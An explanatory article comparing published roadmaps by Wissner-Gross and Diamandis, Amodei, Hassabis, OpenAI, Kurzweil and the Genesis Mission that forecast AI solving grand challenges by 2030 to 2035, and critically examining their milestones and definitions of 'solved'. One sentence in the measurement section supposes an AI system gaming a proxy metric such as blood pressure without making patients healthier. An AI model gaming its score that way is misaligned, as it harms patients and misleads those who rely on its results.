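# Roadmaps for solving grand challenges with AI by 2030 to 2035, and the milestones they assume

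## What the roadmaps promise, and by when

A grand challenge is a large scientific or social problem, such as cancer, fusion power or extreme poverty, that has gone unsolved for decades. Since 2024, the heads of several artificial intelligence (AI) companies, some futurists and the United States government have said that AI could solve or greatly shrink many of these problems within about ten years. A few of them have published roadmaps, which are forecasts or plans that name intermediate steps and give their dates, or at least their order. A milestone is an intermediate step that outsiders can observe and that later steps depend on.

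Most of the dates are closer to 2035 than to 2030, but they are hard to compare because some roadmaps give calendar years and others give a number of years after the arrival of a kind of AI that did not exist when they were written. In the second group, "five to ten years" could end in 2031 or much later.

### The main forecasts

The broadest roadmap is *Solve Everything: Achieving Abundance by 2035*, by the computer scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross and Peter Diamandis, founder of the XPRIZE competitions. It was released online on 15 February 2026 and is 92 pages long, according to Daily Friend's *The giddy side of AI* (2026). In his newsletter, The Innermost Loop, Wissner-Gross described its aim as solving "within a decade" every problem that has made human life "short, expensive, or unfair". He and Diamandis schedule mathematics and code for 2026 and 2027, chemistry and biology for 2028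 to 2031, and energy, climate and food for 2032 to 2035.

Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024, made a forecast mainly about medicine. Amodei is chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. He predicted that biologists working with AI would make 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in 5 to 10 years, which he called the "compressed 21st century". The count begins when "powerful AI" exists, and he defined that term by six properties:

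- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, among them biology, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can, for instance, prove theorems that nobody has proved.
- It can use everything a person working remotely can use (text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard, the internet), and so can order materials or direct an experiment.
- It takes on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and finishes them on its own, asking for clarification when it needs to.
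- It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work on separate tasks or collaborate on one.

He summarizes all this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". His timeline would not begin with a system that met the first condition but could not work unsupervised for a week.

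Amodei wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 or take much longer. On an "aggressive" timeline, he thought his list of cures might arrive 7 to 12 years later. That means 2031 to 2036, which is five to ten years after 2026. These dates therefore assume that powerful AI arrives in 2026, the earliest date he gave, and each year of delay pushes them back by a year.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*, a report on his *60 Minutes* interview broadcast in April 2025, paraphrased him as saying that the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade. Two statements he composed himself are vaguer and don't repeat the ten-year figure. In a post of 22 April 2025, reproduced in ETV Bharat's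 *AI Could Cure All Diseases In 10 Years*, he wrote that AI might "perhaps one day even solve all disease". He again said "one day" at Google's developer conference in 2026, according to FeedBagel's *Google DeepMind CEO claims goal of "solving all disease"*, a digest of a Verge newsletter.

The ten-year version is also odd because Hassabis said in the same interview that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level cognitive abilities, was five to ten years away, which is 2030 to 2035. For disease to end by about 2035, either researchers must do most of the work with narrower tools such as AlphaFold before AGI arrives, or the cures must follow AGI almost immediately.

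OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, have mostly given dates for discoveries but not for cures. In *The Gentle Singularity* (10 June 2025), Altman wrote that 2026 would "likely" bring systems able to "figure out novel insights", and that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. For 2035 he offered only possibilities, each qualified with "maybe", such as the start of space colonization. Five months later, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) was more modest about 2026, forecasting "very small discoveries" that year and "more significant discoveries" for "2028 and beyond", with the caveat that the company could be wrong. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) restated another of the company's dates: an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

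The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil expects people to reach "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medical progress adds more than a year of life expectancy for every year that passes. He estimates that progress now adds about four months a year, according to Time's *Ray Kurzweil*, so the rate would have to triple. His predicted date has slipped from 2030, as reported in Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024), a review of his latest book, to 2032, as reported in Business Today's *Could today's 40-year-olds live forever?* (2026).

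The United States government's programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. More than 15 federal agencies then drew up a list of problems for it. Under drug discovery in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission*, the agencies note that a new drug can take over a decade to reach patients. They intend to halve that time "in ten years" and to double the number of drug treatments. They don't give a starting year, but ten years from the order would be late 2035.

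| Who, and when | What they promise | By when | Counted from | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wissner-Gross and Diamandis, The Innermost Loop, February 2026 | Solutions in every field, from mathematics to energy and food | 2035 | Calendar | Prediction, but for one of three scenarios |
| Amodei, October 2024 | 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine | 5 to 10 years (2031 to 2036 at the earliest) | Arrival of powerful AI | Conditional prediction |
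| Hassabis, as paraphrased by CBS News, April 2025 | End of disease "within reach" | About 2035 | Date of the interview | Prediction of a possibility |
| Hassabis, quoted by FeedBagel, 2026 | "Solving all disease" | "One day" | None | Target |
| Altman, June 2025 | AI with novel insights; abundant intelligence and energy | 2026; the 2030s | Calendar | Prediction |
| OpenAI, November 2025 | Very small discoveries; more significant ones | 2026; 2028 and beyond | Calendar | Prediction |
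| OpenAI, September 2026 | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Calendar | Target |
| Kurzweil, reported by Nautilus, July 2024 | Longevity escape velocity | 2030 | Calendar | Prediction |
| Kurzweil, reported by Business Today, June 2026 | Longevity escape velocity | 2032 | Calendar | Prediction |
| U.S. Department of Energy, for the Genesis Mission launched in November 2025 | Drug development time halved, number of drug treatments doubled | Ten years | No year given | Target |

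### Predictions, conditional predictions and targets

The last column matters because the three kinds of claim fail in different ways, and press coverage tends to report them all as predictions.

Kurzweil's is a plain prediction. If 2032 passes and life expectancy is not rising by more than a year per year, he was wrong.

Amodei's medical forecast is conditional. He explicitly set aside when, or whether, powerful AI will arrive, and asked what would happen in the years after it did. If no such system exists in 2035, the forecast will not have failed, because nobody will have been able to test it. Conditional forecasting is a reasonable way to reason about an uncertain future, but it makes the forecast hard to check. People could argue for years over whether a particular system meets all six conditions for powerful AI, and therefore over when the forecast period began.

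A target states what an organization intends to do, which may differ from what it expects to happen. The agencies behind the Genesis Mission could have set theirs while thinking success unlikely, and they can miss it without having made a wrong prediction. "One day solving all disease" has no date, so it can never be overdue. Organizations can also be generous in judging whether they met their own targets. OpenAI set itself the goal of an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and announced that month that it had met the goal "according to our measurements".

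Two of the forecasts combine predictions with conditions. In The Innermost Loop, Wissner-Gross describes every field as climbing toward a solution "on a predictable schedule". Yet he and Diamandis also lay out three scenarios, and only one ends in abundance by 2035. In another, advertising and bureaucracy absorb the technology, and in the third, a safety disaster freezes progress. They argue that the outcome depends on choices made in a window of roughly 18 months, from February 2026 to about August 2027, so their prediction of "everything by 2035" has a political condition. Altman similarly writes that with abundant intelligence and energy, people can "theoretically" have anything else, and he adds "good governance" in parentheses as a further requirement.

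### What "solved" can mean

Roadmaps vary as much in what they mean by "solved" as in their dates. The word can mean that people understand a problem in principle, that someone has shown a solution working once, that people can buy the solution, or that nearly everyone who needs it has it.

Malaria is a solved problem, or close to one, by three of the four meanings, though it met them at very different times. Scientists have understood the disease in principle since the end of the nineteenth century, when they learned that a parasite causes it and mosquitoes carry it. Trials have since shown that drugs clear the parasite and that vaccines protect some children. Clinics and health ministries can buy both, and the World Health Organization first recommended a malaria vaccine in 2021. But malaria still kills hundreds of thousands of people a year, most of them young children in Africa.

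Amodei separates developing a cure from eradicating a disease, but he argues that a better invention can make distribution easier. Malaria is hard to eradicate partly because patients need treatment again after each new infection, and a single-dose vaccine would make the logistics much simpler. Even so, he guessed that only about half of AI's health benefits would reach the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years, and he was less confident about poverty and economic growth than about inventing new technology. His headline forecast of "reliable prevention and treatment" of nearly all natural infectious disease is therefore mainly about what medicine will be able to do, and for malaria it could come true while many children still went without the vaccine.

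Wissner-Gross and Diamandis set the strictest standard. On The Innermost Loop's L0 to L5 scale, a field counts as "Solved" only when its service is as boring and reliable as tap water. This is close to availability for nearly everyone, so their 2035 date is much bolder than the same date would be for a laboratory result. The comparison also slightly weakens their case, because a large part of the world still lacks safe tap water long after engineers worked out how to supply it. The Genesis Mission's measure is drug treatments that reach patients, which corresponds to availability to buyers.

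Protein folding, the problem of predicting a protein's shape from its sequence, shows why the meanings are easy to confuse. *AI will help us understand the very fabric of reality* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2024) describes it as a 50-year-old grand challenge that AlphaFold solved, which is a fair claim. Within a year AlphaFold had predicted over 200 million structures, and within three years more than 2 million researchers in 190 countries had used it, some of them to develop malaria vaccines. It went from a demonstration to being available to nearly everyone that quickly because its product is data, which costs almost nothing to copy.

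DeepMind spun out Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to turn AlphaFold into drugs. In *Alphabet’s Isomorphic Labs has grand ambitions to ‘solve all diseases’ with AI* (Nolan, 2025), Isomorphic's president, Colin Murdoch, said the company had not yet tested any of its own drugs in humans. By February 2026, it still had not shown that any of its drugs worked in patients. Its cancer drugs were in preclinical testing, and it hoped to begin clinical trials by the end of the year (Fortune, 2026).

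### The chain of milestones the roadmaps share

The roadmaps differ, but they assume much the same sequence: AI becomes able to do research, discoveries come faster, companies and public bodies turn those discoveries into working products, and the products reach most of the people who need them.

The first link has the firmest dates because AI companies control more of it than of any later link. OpenAI's "research intern" is a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system OpenAI wants by March 2028 would do AI research, so it would be narrower than what Amodei calls powerful AI, since an excellent machine-learning researcher might know little about running a malaria trial. If Amodei's window were counted from March 2028 anyway, it would run from 2033 to 2038, mostly after 2035.

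The largest predicted gains are in the speed of discovery. Amodei guesses that powerful AI could make major biological discoveries at least ten times as frequent. Altman imagines doing a decade's worth of research in a year or even a month, though he mainly means AI research. Neither speedup would automatically extend to turning discoveries into products. Hassabis told CBS News that designing a drug might one day take months or weeks, but a designed drug still has to go through trials and be manufactured. Manufacturers call the gap between a discovery and a commercially viable product the "valley of death", and the U.S. Department of Energy describes it as the biggest challenge in industrial manufacturing.

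The links need not run in strict order, and grand challenges are stuck at different ones. Alzheimer's disease is stuck early, because researchers do not know what causes it. Fusion power is stuck at the product, because physicists understand the reaction but nobody sells electricity from it. Malaria is stuck mostly at distribution, where more money and better logistics would save lives without any new discovery. A roadmap that relies on AI to speed up research therefore offers much more for Alzheimer's than for malaria, unless the research produces something easier to distribute, such as a single-dose vaccine.

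Distribution is also the step with the fewest dates. Amodei offers one of the few numbers, guessing that about half the benefits will reach the poorest countries in 5 to 10 years. In the same statement that forecast significant discoveries from 2028, OpenAI expected everyday life to keep feeling "surprisingly constant", because the way people live "has a lot of inertia even with much better tools".

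## Solve Everything: a dated sequence from mathematics to energy

Wissner-Gross and Diamandis regard expert attention as the last scarce resource. A hospital employs a limited number of radiologists, and perhaps a few dozen people in the world can work on a given hard problem in mathematics. In the post announcing their essay, The Innermost Loop's *Solve Everything*, Wissner-Gross writes that AI is pushing the price of such thinking toward the price of electricity. He argues that once thinking is that cheap, the important question is what people use it for.

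He gave a working definition of "solved" on *Moonshots*, the podcast he and Diamandis host with Salim Ismail and Dave Blundin. According to the transcript in StationLM's *The AI CEO Arrives* (2026), a field is solved once people can get more solutions by adding computing power. This definition is much easier to meet than the tap-water standard at the top of his and Diamandis's scale. Drug design could meet it while patients still waited years for the drugs, so a date for "solving biology" means little unless it specifies which definition it uses.

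### How a field becomes solvable

The essay's central idea is the "Targeting System", a benchmark designed to direct work toward a goal, whereas an ordinary benchmark is a set of test problems that shows which AI system is ahead. In The Innermost Loop, Wissner-Gross says a Targeting System has to be legible, adversarial and payable. Presumably this means that anyone can tell whether an attempt succeeded, that people have tried hard to cheat the test, and that success earns money. If a measurement has all three properties, he expects capital and computing power to flow to the problem without central direction.

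Diamandis used health care as an example on the podcast. A clinic that counts patients seen per hour will produce short visits, but if it counted patients who were still healthy five years later, the clinic and any AI it used would work quite differently. He and Wissner-Gross want the same change throughout the economy. For instance, customers would pay a law firm for a sound contract rather than for its lawyers' hours.

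This could work especially well for AI because many training methods need an automatic score. If a system's answers can be checked immediately, it can practise on millions of attempts. Wissner-Gross made this point on the podcast when he called for more and harder benchmarks.

The Targeting System is one layer of a nine-layer "Industrial Intelligence Stack", which Wissner-Gross and Diamandis present as a recipe for turning any messy field into one that computing power can solve. They mention fusion containment as a candidate. Fusion fuel has to be hotter than 100 million degrees Celsius, so most designs use magnetic fields to keep it away from solid walls. The layers below come from Wissner-Gross's account on the podcast, and the fusion column is an illustration.

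| Layer | What it supplies | In fusion containment |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The goal | Hold the fuel steady long enough to run a power plant |
| Task taxonomy | A map of the tasks that make up the goal | Starting the reaction, shaping the fuel, predicting instabilities |
| Observability | Data that reveal progress | Magnetic and temperature sensors, records of past runs |
| Targeting System | The scored and paid test | A payment for each minute of stable operation at an agreed output |
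| Models | AI that proposes solutions | A program that works out how to adjust the magnets |
| Actuation | A way to act on the world | Magnet coils and heating equipment |
| Verification and red teaming | Attempts to make the solution fail | Outside engineers trying to destabilize the fuel |
| Governance | Rules and accountability | A licence from a nuclear regulator |
| Distribution | Delivery to users | The same controller in every plant of that design |

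A field moves from L0 to L5 as people put these layers in place. At L0, which Wissner-Gross and Diamandis call "The Muddle", nobody agrees on the rules. One fusion laboratory might promote its temperatures and another its longest run, and an investor could not tell which was closer to a power plant. The field would move up when the laboratories agreed on a common score and shared comparable data, and again when they could repeat a good run on demand. At higher levels, software would control the fuel, and engineers would step in only for unusual faults. At L5, plant operators would rarely think about containment.

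In *Solve Everything*, the money comes from a loop called the "Abundance Flywheel". Investors commit computing power to a hard problem and keep research going until it is solved. The field then turns from a craft into a utility, and the investors keep the surplus and invest it in the next problem. Keeping the surplus is the weak point, because if a service really becomes as cheap and routine as tap water, competition will pass most of the gain to customers and leave less to reinvest. DeepMind, for example, gave away the protein structures that AlphaFold predicted.

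### Three phases in ten years

The "Solution Wavefront" is their schedule for which fields fall and when.

In phase one of *Solve Everything*, 2026 and 2027, mathematics, code and physics become "formal verification utilities". Formal verification means that software checks every step of a proof or program, so nobody has to trust the person or machine that wrote it. In a prologue scene set in 2026, checking costs cents per theorem, and a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directs a group of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to write guidance software for clearing debris from orbit. The work takes him four hours and costs as much as a pizza. In the story, a government laboratory would have needed three years and $50 million to do it in 2024.

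Phase two, from 2028 to 2031, covers chemistry, materials science and biology. The biology depends on the virtual cell, a computer model meant to predict how a living cell responds to a drug or a genetic change. In another scene from the prologue, by 2030 people subscribe to "Normal Liver Function" instead of buying pills.

Energy, climate, food and infrastructure come next, from 2032 to 2035. In the last scene, set in 2035, medicine has passed longevity escape velocity, which Kurzweil currently expects in 2032. On the podcast, Wissner-Gross also predicted a Dyson swarm in the early 2030s, meaning a vast set of solar collectors orbiting the Sun.

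The order fits the theory in "Solve Everything" because it roughly follows how long it takes to check an answer. A computer can check a proof in seconds or minutes. A chemist may need days or weeks to make and test a compound, and an energy company needs years to find out whether a new kind of power plant runs reliably.

Physics does not fit neatly into the sequence. Wissner-Gross put it in phase one in the announcement, but on the podcast he listed it with chemistry and biology in the second wave. Parts of physics probably belong in each phase, because a computer can check whether a derivation is correct, but finding out whether it describes nature takes an experiment. Fundamental physics is also one of the essay's fifteen "moonshots", which would be an odd choice if physics were due to become a utility by the end of 2027.

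### The moonshots

The moonshots are missions that Wissner-Gross and Diamandis consider good uses for this capacity. Each has benchmarks, milestone dates and guardrails. The table gives the finish line for five of them and the phase that covers each one's field.

| Moonshot | Finish line | Phase covering its field |
|---|---|---|
| Human organs made on demand | No more transplant waiting lists | Biology, 2028 to 2031 |
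| Longer healthy life | Twice the healthy human lifespan | Biology, 2028 to 2031 |
| Synthetic food systems | An end to hunger | Food, 2032 to 2035 |
| Fusion power | Commercial operation | Energy, 2032 to 2035 |
| Personal AI tutors | One for every child on Earth | None of the three names education |

Solve Everything sets stricter completion criteria for some moonshots than for others. Mind uploading needs only a demonstration, so one laboratory success would count. The tutors have to reach every child, including those without reliable electricity. The organ transplant waiting list is a good measure because hospitals already keep it and outsiders can see whether it has been eliminated.

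The goal of doubling healthy lifespan is the hardest to check. People now live a little over 60 healthy years on average, so doubling that would mean more than 120, which nobody can observe by 2035. Researchers would have to rely on an early sign, such as a blood test that estimates how fast a person is ageing, and they would need decades to confirm that the test was right.

Wissner-Gross and Diamandis justify aiming so high with "spillover", the idea that solving the hardest problem in a field produces the tools for the rest of it. Growing organs is a plausible example. To grow a working kidney, a team would have to learn to grow dense networks of blood vessels, and the same technique would help others make realistic tissue for testing drugs.

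### Eighteen months to set the rules

The two men believe that decisions made by about August 2027 will shape how societies use AI for decades. These decisions concern technical standards, data rights, chip supply chains and, above all, who defines the scores that AI systems work toward. They compare them to the QWERTY keyboard, a nineteenth-century layout that people still use. The keyboard is a good example of a standard outlasting the reasons for it, but it doesn't support an 18-month window, which Diamandis extended to two years on the podcast.

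A co-host objected that this kind of lock-in is often a political choice, caused by closed data or by companies capturing their regulators. Wissner-Gross replied that the world seemed to be heading for several spheres of influence, each of which could lock itself in separately. If he is right, the window matters less than he suggests, because a region that chose badly could copy its neighbours.

"Solve Everything" names three scenarios that could follow the window: the "Muddle Path", the "Dark Path" and the "Bright Path", which ends in abundance. The announcement gives no probabilities for them, so someone could endorse the schedule whether they thought the Bright Path had a one-in-ten chance or was nearly certain.

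Wissner-Gross illustrated the optimistic first path on the podcast by describing a short film he had made about the early 2030s, in which economic output doubles or triples every year. By comparison, an economy growing 3% a year takes about 23 years to double.

### What measurement can and cannot do

Protein folding is the authors' best evidence that a field can collapse suddenly. Wissner-Gross said on the podcast that a doctoral student once needed five years or more to determine the structure of one protein, and that AlphaFold 3 then did the job for many millions almost overnight. (The 200 million predictions came from the previous version, AlphaFold 2. AlphaFold 3 extended the method to the way proteins bind to other molecules.)

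Protein folding also had an excellent scoring system. Every two years from 1994, the organizers of a contest called CASP asked teams to predict structures that laboratories had worked out but not yet published. The scoring was legible and hard to cheat, since nobody could look up the answers. Yet progress was slow for most of the 26 years before AlphaFold 2 approached the accuracy of laboratory methods in 2020. The contest probably helped attract DeepMind to the problem, and it showed that the company had succeeded, but the solution also needed a public archive of more than 100,000 structures from decades of laboratory work, and kinds of neural network that nobody had invented in 1994.

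Fusion is harder to explain with this theory. No company sells fusion electricity, even though physicists have had an agreed way to score containment since 1957, when the British engineer John Lawson published the combination of density, temperature and time that a reactor would need.

Offering payment for reaching a target sometimes helps. Diamandis's XPRIZE organization offered $10 million for a private crewed spacecraft, and a team won it in 2004. With Google's backing, it later offered up to $30 million for a private robotic landing on the Moon. That prize had clear rules and real funding, but it expired in 2018 without a winner.

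Wissner-Gross and Diamandis have a reasonable answer to this. Scoring is only one of their nine layers, and none of these older efforts had today's AI in the model layer. Perhaps fusion has had the right metric since 1957 and lacked only enough cheap intelligence, and the old cases can't rule that out. But then the argument depends mostly on AI, and Wissner-Gross's claim that money and cognition will clear a well-measured target "automatically" is stronger than his framework supports.

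How quickly the score arrives also matters. Suppose a hospital adopted Diamandis's measure in 2027 and started counting patients who stayed healthy for five years. It would get its first full result in 2032 and, if it changed its methods in response, its second in 2037, so it could learn from only one round before 2035. It could use a quicker substitute such as blood pressure, but an AI system rewarded for lowering blood pressure may find ways to do so that don't make patients healthier. Adversarial testing is meant to catch such failures and would catch some of them, but a conclusive test would still take five years.

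Even in software, where results are scored quickly, small errors in the setup can be expensive. Blundin said on the podcast that he sets about 250 AI agents to work on a problem at once. They solve it if the surrounding structure is right, but a slight error in that structure leaves him with useless output and a $2,000 bill. He asked whether the layers of the stack were real engineering or just concepts. Wissner-Gross said they were some of each, and that AI models increasingly write the structure themselves.

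### If the virtual cell is late

Wissner-Gross's dates for biology depend on a virtual cell, since he expects the field to be solved "once the Virtual Cell comes online". Nobody has yet built one that can replace laboratory testing in general, and it is unclear how much of the schedule would slip if it arrived late.

Medicine would be delayed most. Even if the Genesis Mission had already met its target and cut drug development to about five years, a virtual cell that arrived in 2028 would lead to the first medicines for patients in about 2033. If the virtual cell arrived in 2031, at the end of phase two, those medicines would reach patients in about 2036, after the 2035 deadline. Manufactured organs would also need trials in patients, so a delay would affect them in much the same way.

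Energy barely depends on a model of a cell. Fusion needs better materials and better control of the fuel, neither of which requires such a model, and the same is true of power grids and most infrastructure. Food depends on it to some extent, because synthetic food relies partly on engineered microbes or cultured animal cells. The model could affect energy indirectly through the flywheel, since profits from biology are meant to help pay for the next targets, but investors already fund energy for their own reasons.

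So if the virtual cell came late, the health promises would be missed, but phase three could still go ahead. The more serious threat to phase three is that its products are large, physical and subject to local permission. Wissner-Gross and Diamandis blame this problem on the Muddle, which also includes the bureaucracies and pricing habits that reward effort over results. Ismail pressed them on this, arguing that regulation, incentives and existing power structures now cause more scarcity than lack of technology does, and that somebody has to rebuild those institutions because going around them won't be enough. Wissner-Gross accepted that distribution matters, but asked whether it might be easier to make the pie larger than to divide it differently.

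Another exchange in the episode suggests that his first instinct is to go around institutions. When the hosts discussed a New York bill that would halt data centre construction, Wissner-Gross predicted that computing would move into orbit. That is at least conceivable for computing, but a regional power grid or water system has to be built where its customers live, under whatever rules apply there.

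### What supports the dates

Wissner-Gross and Diamandis base the sequence partly on a theory of history. In their account, the scientific revolution was a war on ignorance, the industrial revolution a war on the limits of muscle, and the digital revolution a war on distance, while the present revolution is a war on the scarcity of attention. Each moves from scarcity through measurement and new institutions to abundance. Even if this account is right, it gives no reason to prefer 2035 to 2060. The industrial revolution took generations, so if past revolutions are any guide to speed, they suggest a slower schedule, and the 2035 date depends on AI being an exception.

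In its prologue, *Solve Everything* describes the scenes of 2026, 2030 and 2035 as extrapolations from its own stack and the stack's "economic physics". The scenes show what the framework implies if it is correct, so they aren't the missing evidence.

The podcast's hosts gave some evidence that AI development is speeding up, citing a fall in the time between OpenAI's model releases from 97 days to 29. Wissner-Gross attributed the change to fiercer competition and faster training methods. Only the faster training methods bear on his forecast, and more frequent releases may simply contain smaller improvements.

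Ismail made the most direct criticism of the schedule. He said that "Solve Everything" treats its maturity levels as a law of nature, when they are really a way of classifying industries, and that some industries, such as self-driving cars, get stuck partway up. Wissner-Gross conceded that "it's only a model" and that people could quibble about the number of levels, but he maintained that one field after another is yielding to automated intelligence. His reply addresses the classification better than the dates, because a field can be yielding and still take 20 years.

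He and Diamandis also said that the essay is partly about how events should unfold. In the announcement, Wissner-Gross calls it an attempt to turn exponential progress into a "construction schedule". It is probably fairest to read the dates that way, as the order of the work and when it could all be finished if nothing went wrong, rather than as a forecast.

The end date also predates the current generation of AI. Diamandis and Steven Kotler published *Abundance* in 2012, and The Christian Science Monitor's review reported that they thought all its goals could be achieved within 25 years, or by 2037. The reviewer expected readers to balk at the idea of hunger ending by 2035. If Diamandis reached nearly the same date before large language models existed, it is hard to tell how much their progress contributed to it, though one could credit him with a steady forecast that technology has since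 caught up with.

Both men have a financial interest in people believing the schedule. Wissner-Gross founded Physical Superintelligence, a company that is trying to solve physics by this method, and he disclosed the connection on the podcast. He has also backed and advised more than 40 technology companies, according to his online biography, *Dr. Alexander D. Wissner-Gross*. Diamandis set up Fountain Life, a longevity clinic, and told The New Yorker that its clients were already on their way to freedom from disease (*How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It*, 2025). These interests are a reason to want evidence from people with less at stake, though they don't make the two men's arguments wrong.

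Reviewers outside their circle have been kinder to the essay than one might expect. Down and Granados (2026) called it a "bold manifesto" in *Can AI Solve Everything by 2035?*, an episode of their book podcast. The columnist Steven Boykey Sidley wrote in Daily Friend that it had drawn both praise and derision. His own first reaction was scorn, but he then decided that a careful optimistic forecast deserved a hearing because gloomy ones about AI had become so common. He thought none of the fifteen goals unrealistic in principle, and questioned only the timeline and whether the benefits would be shared fairly.

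Sidley cites history as evidence for optimism. Extreme poverty has fallen from more than 80% of the world's population in 1800 to less than 10% today, and life expectancy has more than doubled. Those gains took two centuries, and Wissner-Gross and Diamandis promise changes of that size in ten years. Sidley does not claim to settle whether that is possible. He found many sharp critics who accused the wider abundance movement of magical thinking, but chose to set them aside "just for today".

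## A century of progress in five to ten years after powerful AI

Wissner-Gross and Diamandis start from an end date and fit each field's progress into the time before it. Amodei instead starts by imagining that powerful AI already exists, and asks how much it could speed up biology before something other than intelligence became the limit. He estimates about ten times. He is also more selective about what he predicts. He thinks mind uploading, one of their moonshots, is almost certainly possible in principle but probably out of reach in the 5 to 10 years he considers.

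### Five limits on what intelligence can do

Amodei rejects two extreme views. One is that an AI smarter than any human would solve everything within days. The other is that extra intelligence would add very little, because data and institutions already limit the pace of progress. He credits the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matt Yglesias with raising the second view, though he doubts that either fully believes it.

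His own approach comes from economics. An air force with idle planes gains a lot from hiring another pilot, but one that has run out of planes gains almost nothing. Amodei wants to treat intelligence the same way and ask how much a little more of it would help with a given task. He calls this the "marginal returns to intelligence". The returns shrink when something else is scarce, and he lists five things that could be:

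- Speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments can't begin until an earlier one has finished.
- Data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator measurements to choose between them, and a cleverer physicist would face the same shortage.
- Intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially, so a huge increase in computing power lets people predict only slightly further ahead.
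- Constraints from humans. Laws, habits and fears hold back some technologies that work, such as nuclear power and supersonic flight.
- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, and a computer needs a minimum amount of energy to erase each bit.

Only the physical laws are absolute limits. Amodei expects AI to find ways around the others over time, for example by developing cell tests that replace slow animal experiments. If so, progress would be slowest just after powerful AI arrived, and someone checking the forecast two years in might see little change and wrongly conclude that it had failed.

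Amodei thinks the main obstacles in biology are slow experiments, poor data and the complexity of living things. The AI he has in mind is a "virtual biologist" that invents new methods, decides which experiments to run, and directs robots or people to run them, as the head of a laboratory directs graduate students. Many biologists expect AI to help only with analysis, since a better program can't make up for bad measurements, but Amodei thinks they have the wrong job in mind. AlphaFold is only partial evidence that a virtual biologist would work, and he calls it a proof of principle in a narrow domain.

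### Why ten times and not a hundred

The tenfold figure depends on Amodei's estimate that biologists make about one major discovery a year, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of all progress in the field. Most of his examples are tools for measuring or changing living things, such as genome sequencing, CRISPR gene editing, mRNA vaccines, and CAR-T therapy, in which doctors reprogram a patient's immune cells to attack a cancer.

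He gives several reasons for thinking that a shortage of talent, more than slow experiments, limits biologists to about one major discovery a year. A few researchers make most of these discoveries, often more than one each, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many of the discoveries could have been made years earlier. Successful projects also tend to start as low-budget side projects that few people thought promising. He also thinks that many and perhaps most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI researchers could pursue many at once. Ten major discoveries a year for 5 to 10 years would come to 50 to 100, as many as biologists would otherwise make in 50 to 100 years.

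CRISPR is his main example of a late discovery. He writes that biologists had known of it since the 1980s as part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to realize it could edit genes. In a later interview, transcribed in Sozai's *Anthropic’s CEO*, he said the idea came from someone attending a lecture on bacterial immunity, and that the connection "could have been made 30 years ago".

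The history of CRISPR only partly supports Amodei's argument. Japanese researchers reported the repeated DNA sequences in 1987 but didn't know what they did. The first strong clue came in 2005, when several groups matched the DNA between the repeats to the DNA of viruses, using sequence databases that had been tiny in 1987. Experiments confirmed the immune function in 2007, and in 2012 biochemists showed that they could program the system to cut DNA at a chosen place. A brilliant biologist might have saved a few of those last years, and perhaps more by guessing the function early. But for much of those 25 years biologists lacked data, which is one of the limits on progress that Amodei himself lists.

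His other examples are mixed too. He says that a lack of support from other scientists delayed promising work such as mRNA vaccines. That constraint came from people, and a second gifted inventor might have met the same refusals, although an AI system with its own laboratory budget wouldn't have to persuade a grant committee. Genome sequencing was a large and expensive effort, since the first human genome took an international programme about 13 years and roughly $3 billion. Hindsight also makes the argument look stronger than it is, because the ideas that worked now seem obvious, and people forget the equally promising ones that failed.

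Even if major discoveries came ten times as often, the rest of biology would have to keep up. If those discoveries drove exactly half of progress and the other half continued at today's pace, overall progress would be 5.5 times as fast (half of ten plus half of one), and 5 to 10 years would bring about 28 to 55 years' worth. Amodei argues that everything else "mostly follows" from the major discoveries, and that powerful AI would also do the routine work. This argument is more convincing for laboratory work than for clinical trials, even if he is right that a very effective drug could get through trials in about a year.

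Amodei is "very skeptical" that biologists could make 100 years of progress in one year, yet he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10, which is at least as fast. The difference is that the longer period leaves more time for each project. If a treatment requires four rounds of mouse experiments and each round takes six months, the work takes two years however many geniuses are thinking about it. But a million geniuses could develop many different treatments during those two years. Serial dependence, the need to finish one experiment or discovery before the next can begin, therefore sets a minimum time for each project without limiting how many can run at once. Amodei's tenfold figure is a guess that takes this minimum into account. He doesn't derive it from a calculation that would rule out fivefold or fiftyfold.

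Some readers thought Amodei was too cautious. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objected that he seemed to assume AI would stay only a bit smarter than the smartest humans for 5 to 10 years, without arguing why it would stop there. In a footnote quoted in the thread, Amodei says powerful AI will probably build even more powerful AI, but that this will matter less than people imagine because of diminishing returns to intelligence. That is a fair answer if the speed of experiments limits progress. But he also expects intelligence to find ways around the limits eventually, and a much smarter AI should find them sooner.

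### What he expects medicine to achieve

| Problem | What he expects | Why | What might remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections | Twentieth-century successes; mRNA vaccines | Fast-evolving, drug-resistant strains |
| Cancer | Deaths and new cases down by 95% or more | Death rates already falling about 2% a year | Some rare, difficult cancers |
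| Genetic disease | Prevention of most cases, and cures for most people who already have one | Embryo screening; a safer successor to CRISPR | Diseases affecting cells throughout the body |
| Alzheimer's disease | Prevention, possibly by simple means | Better measurement could reveal the cause | Damage that has already happened |
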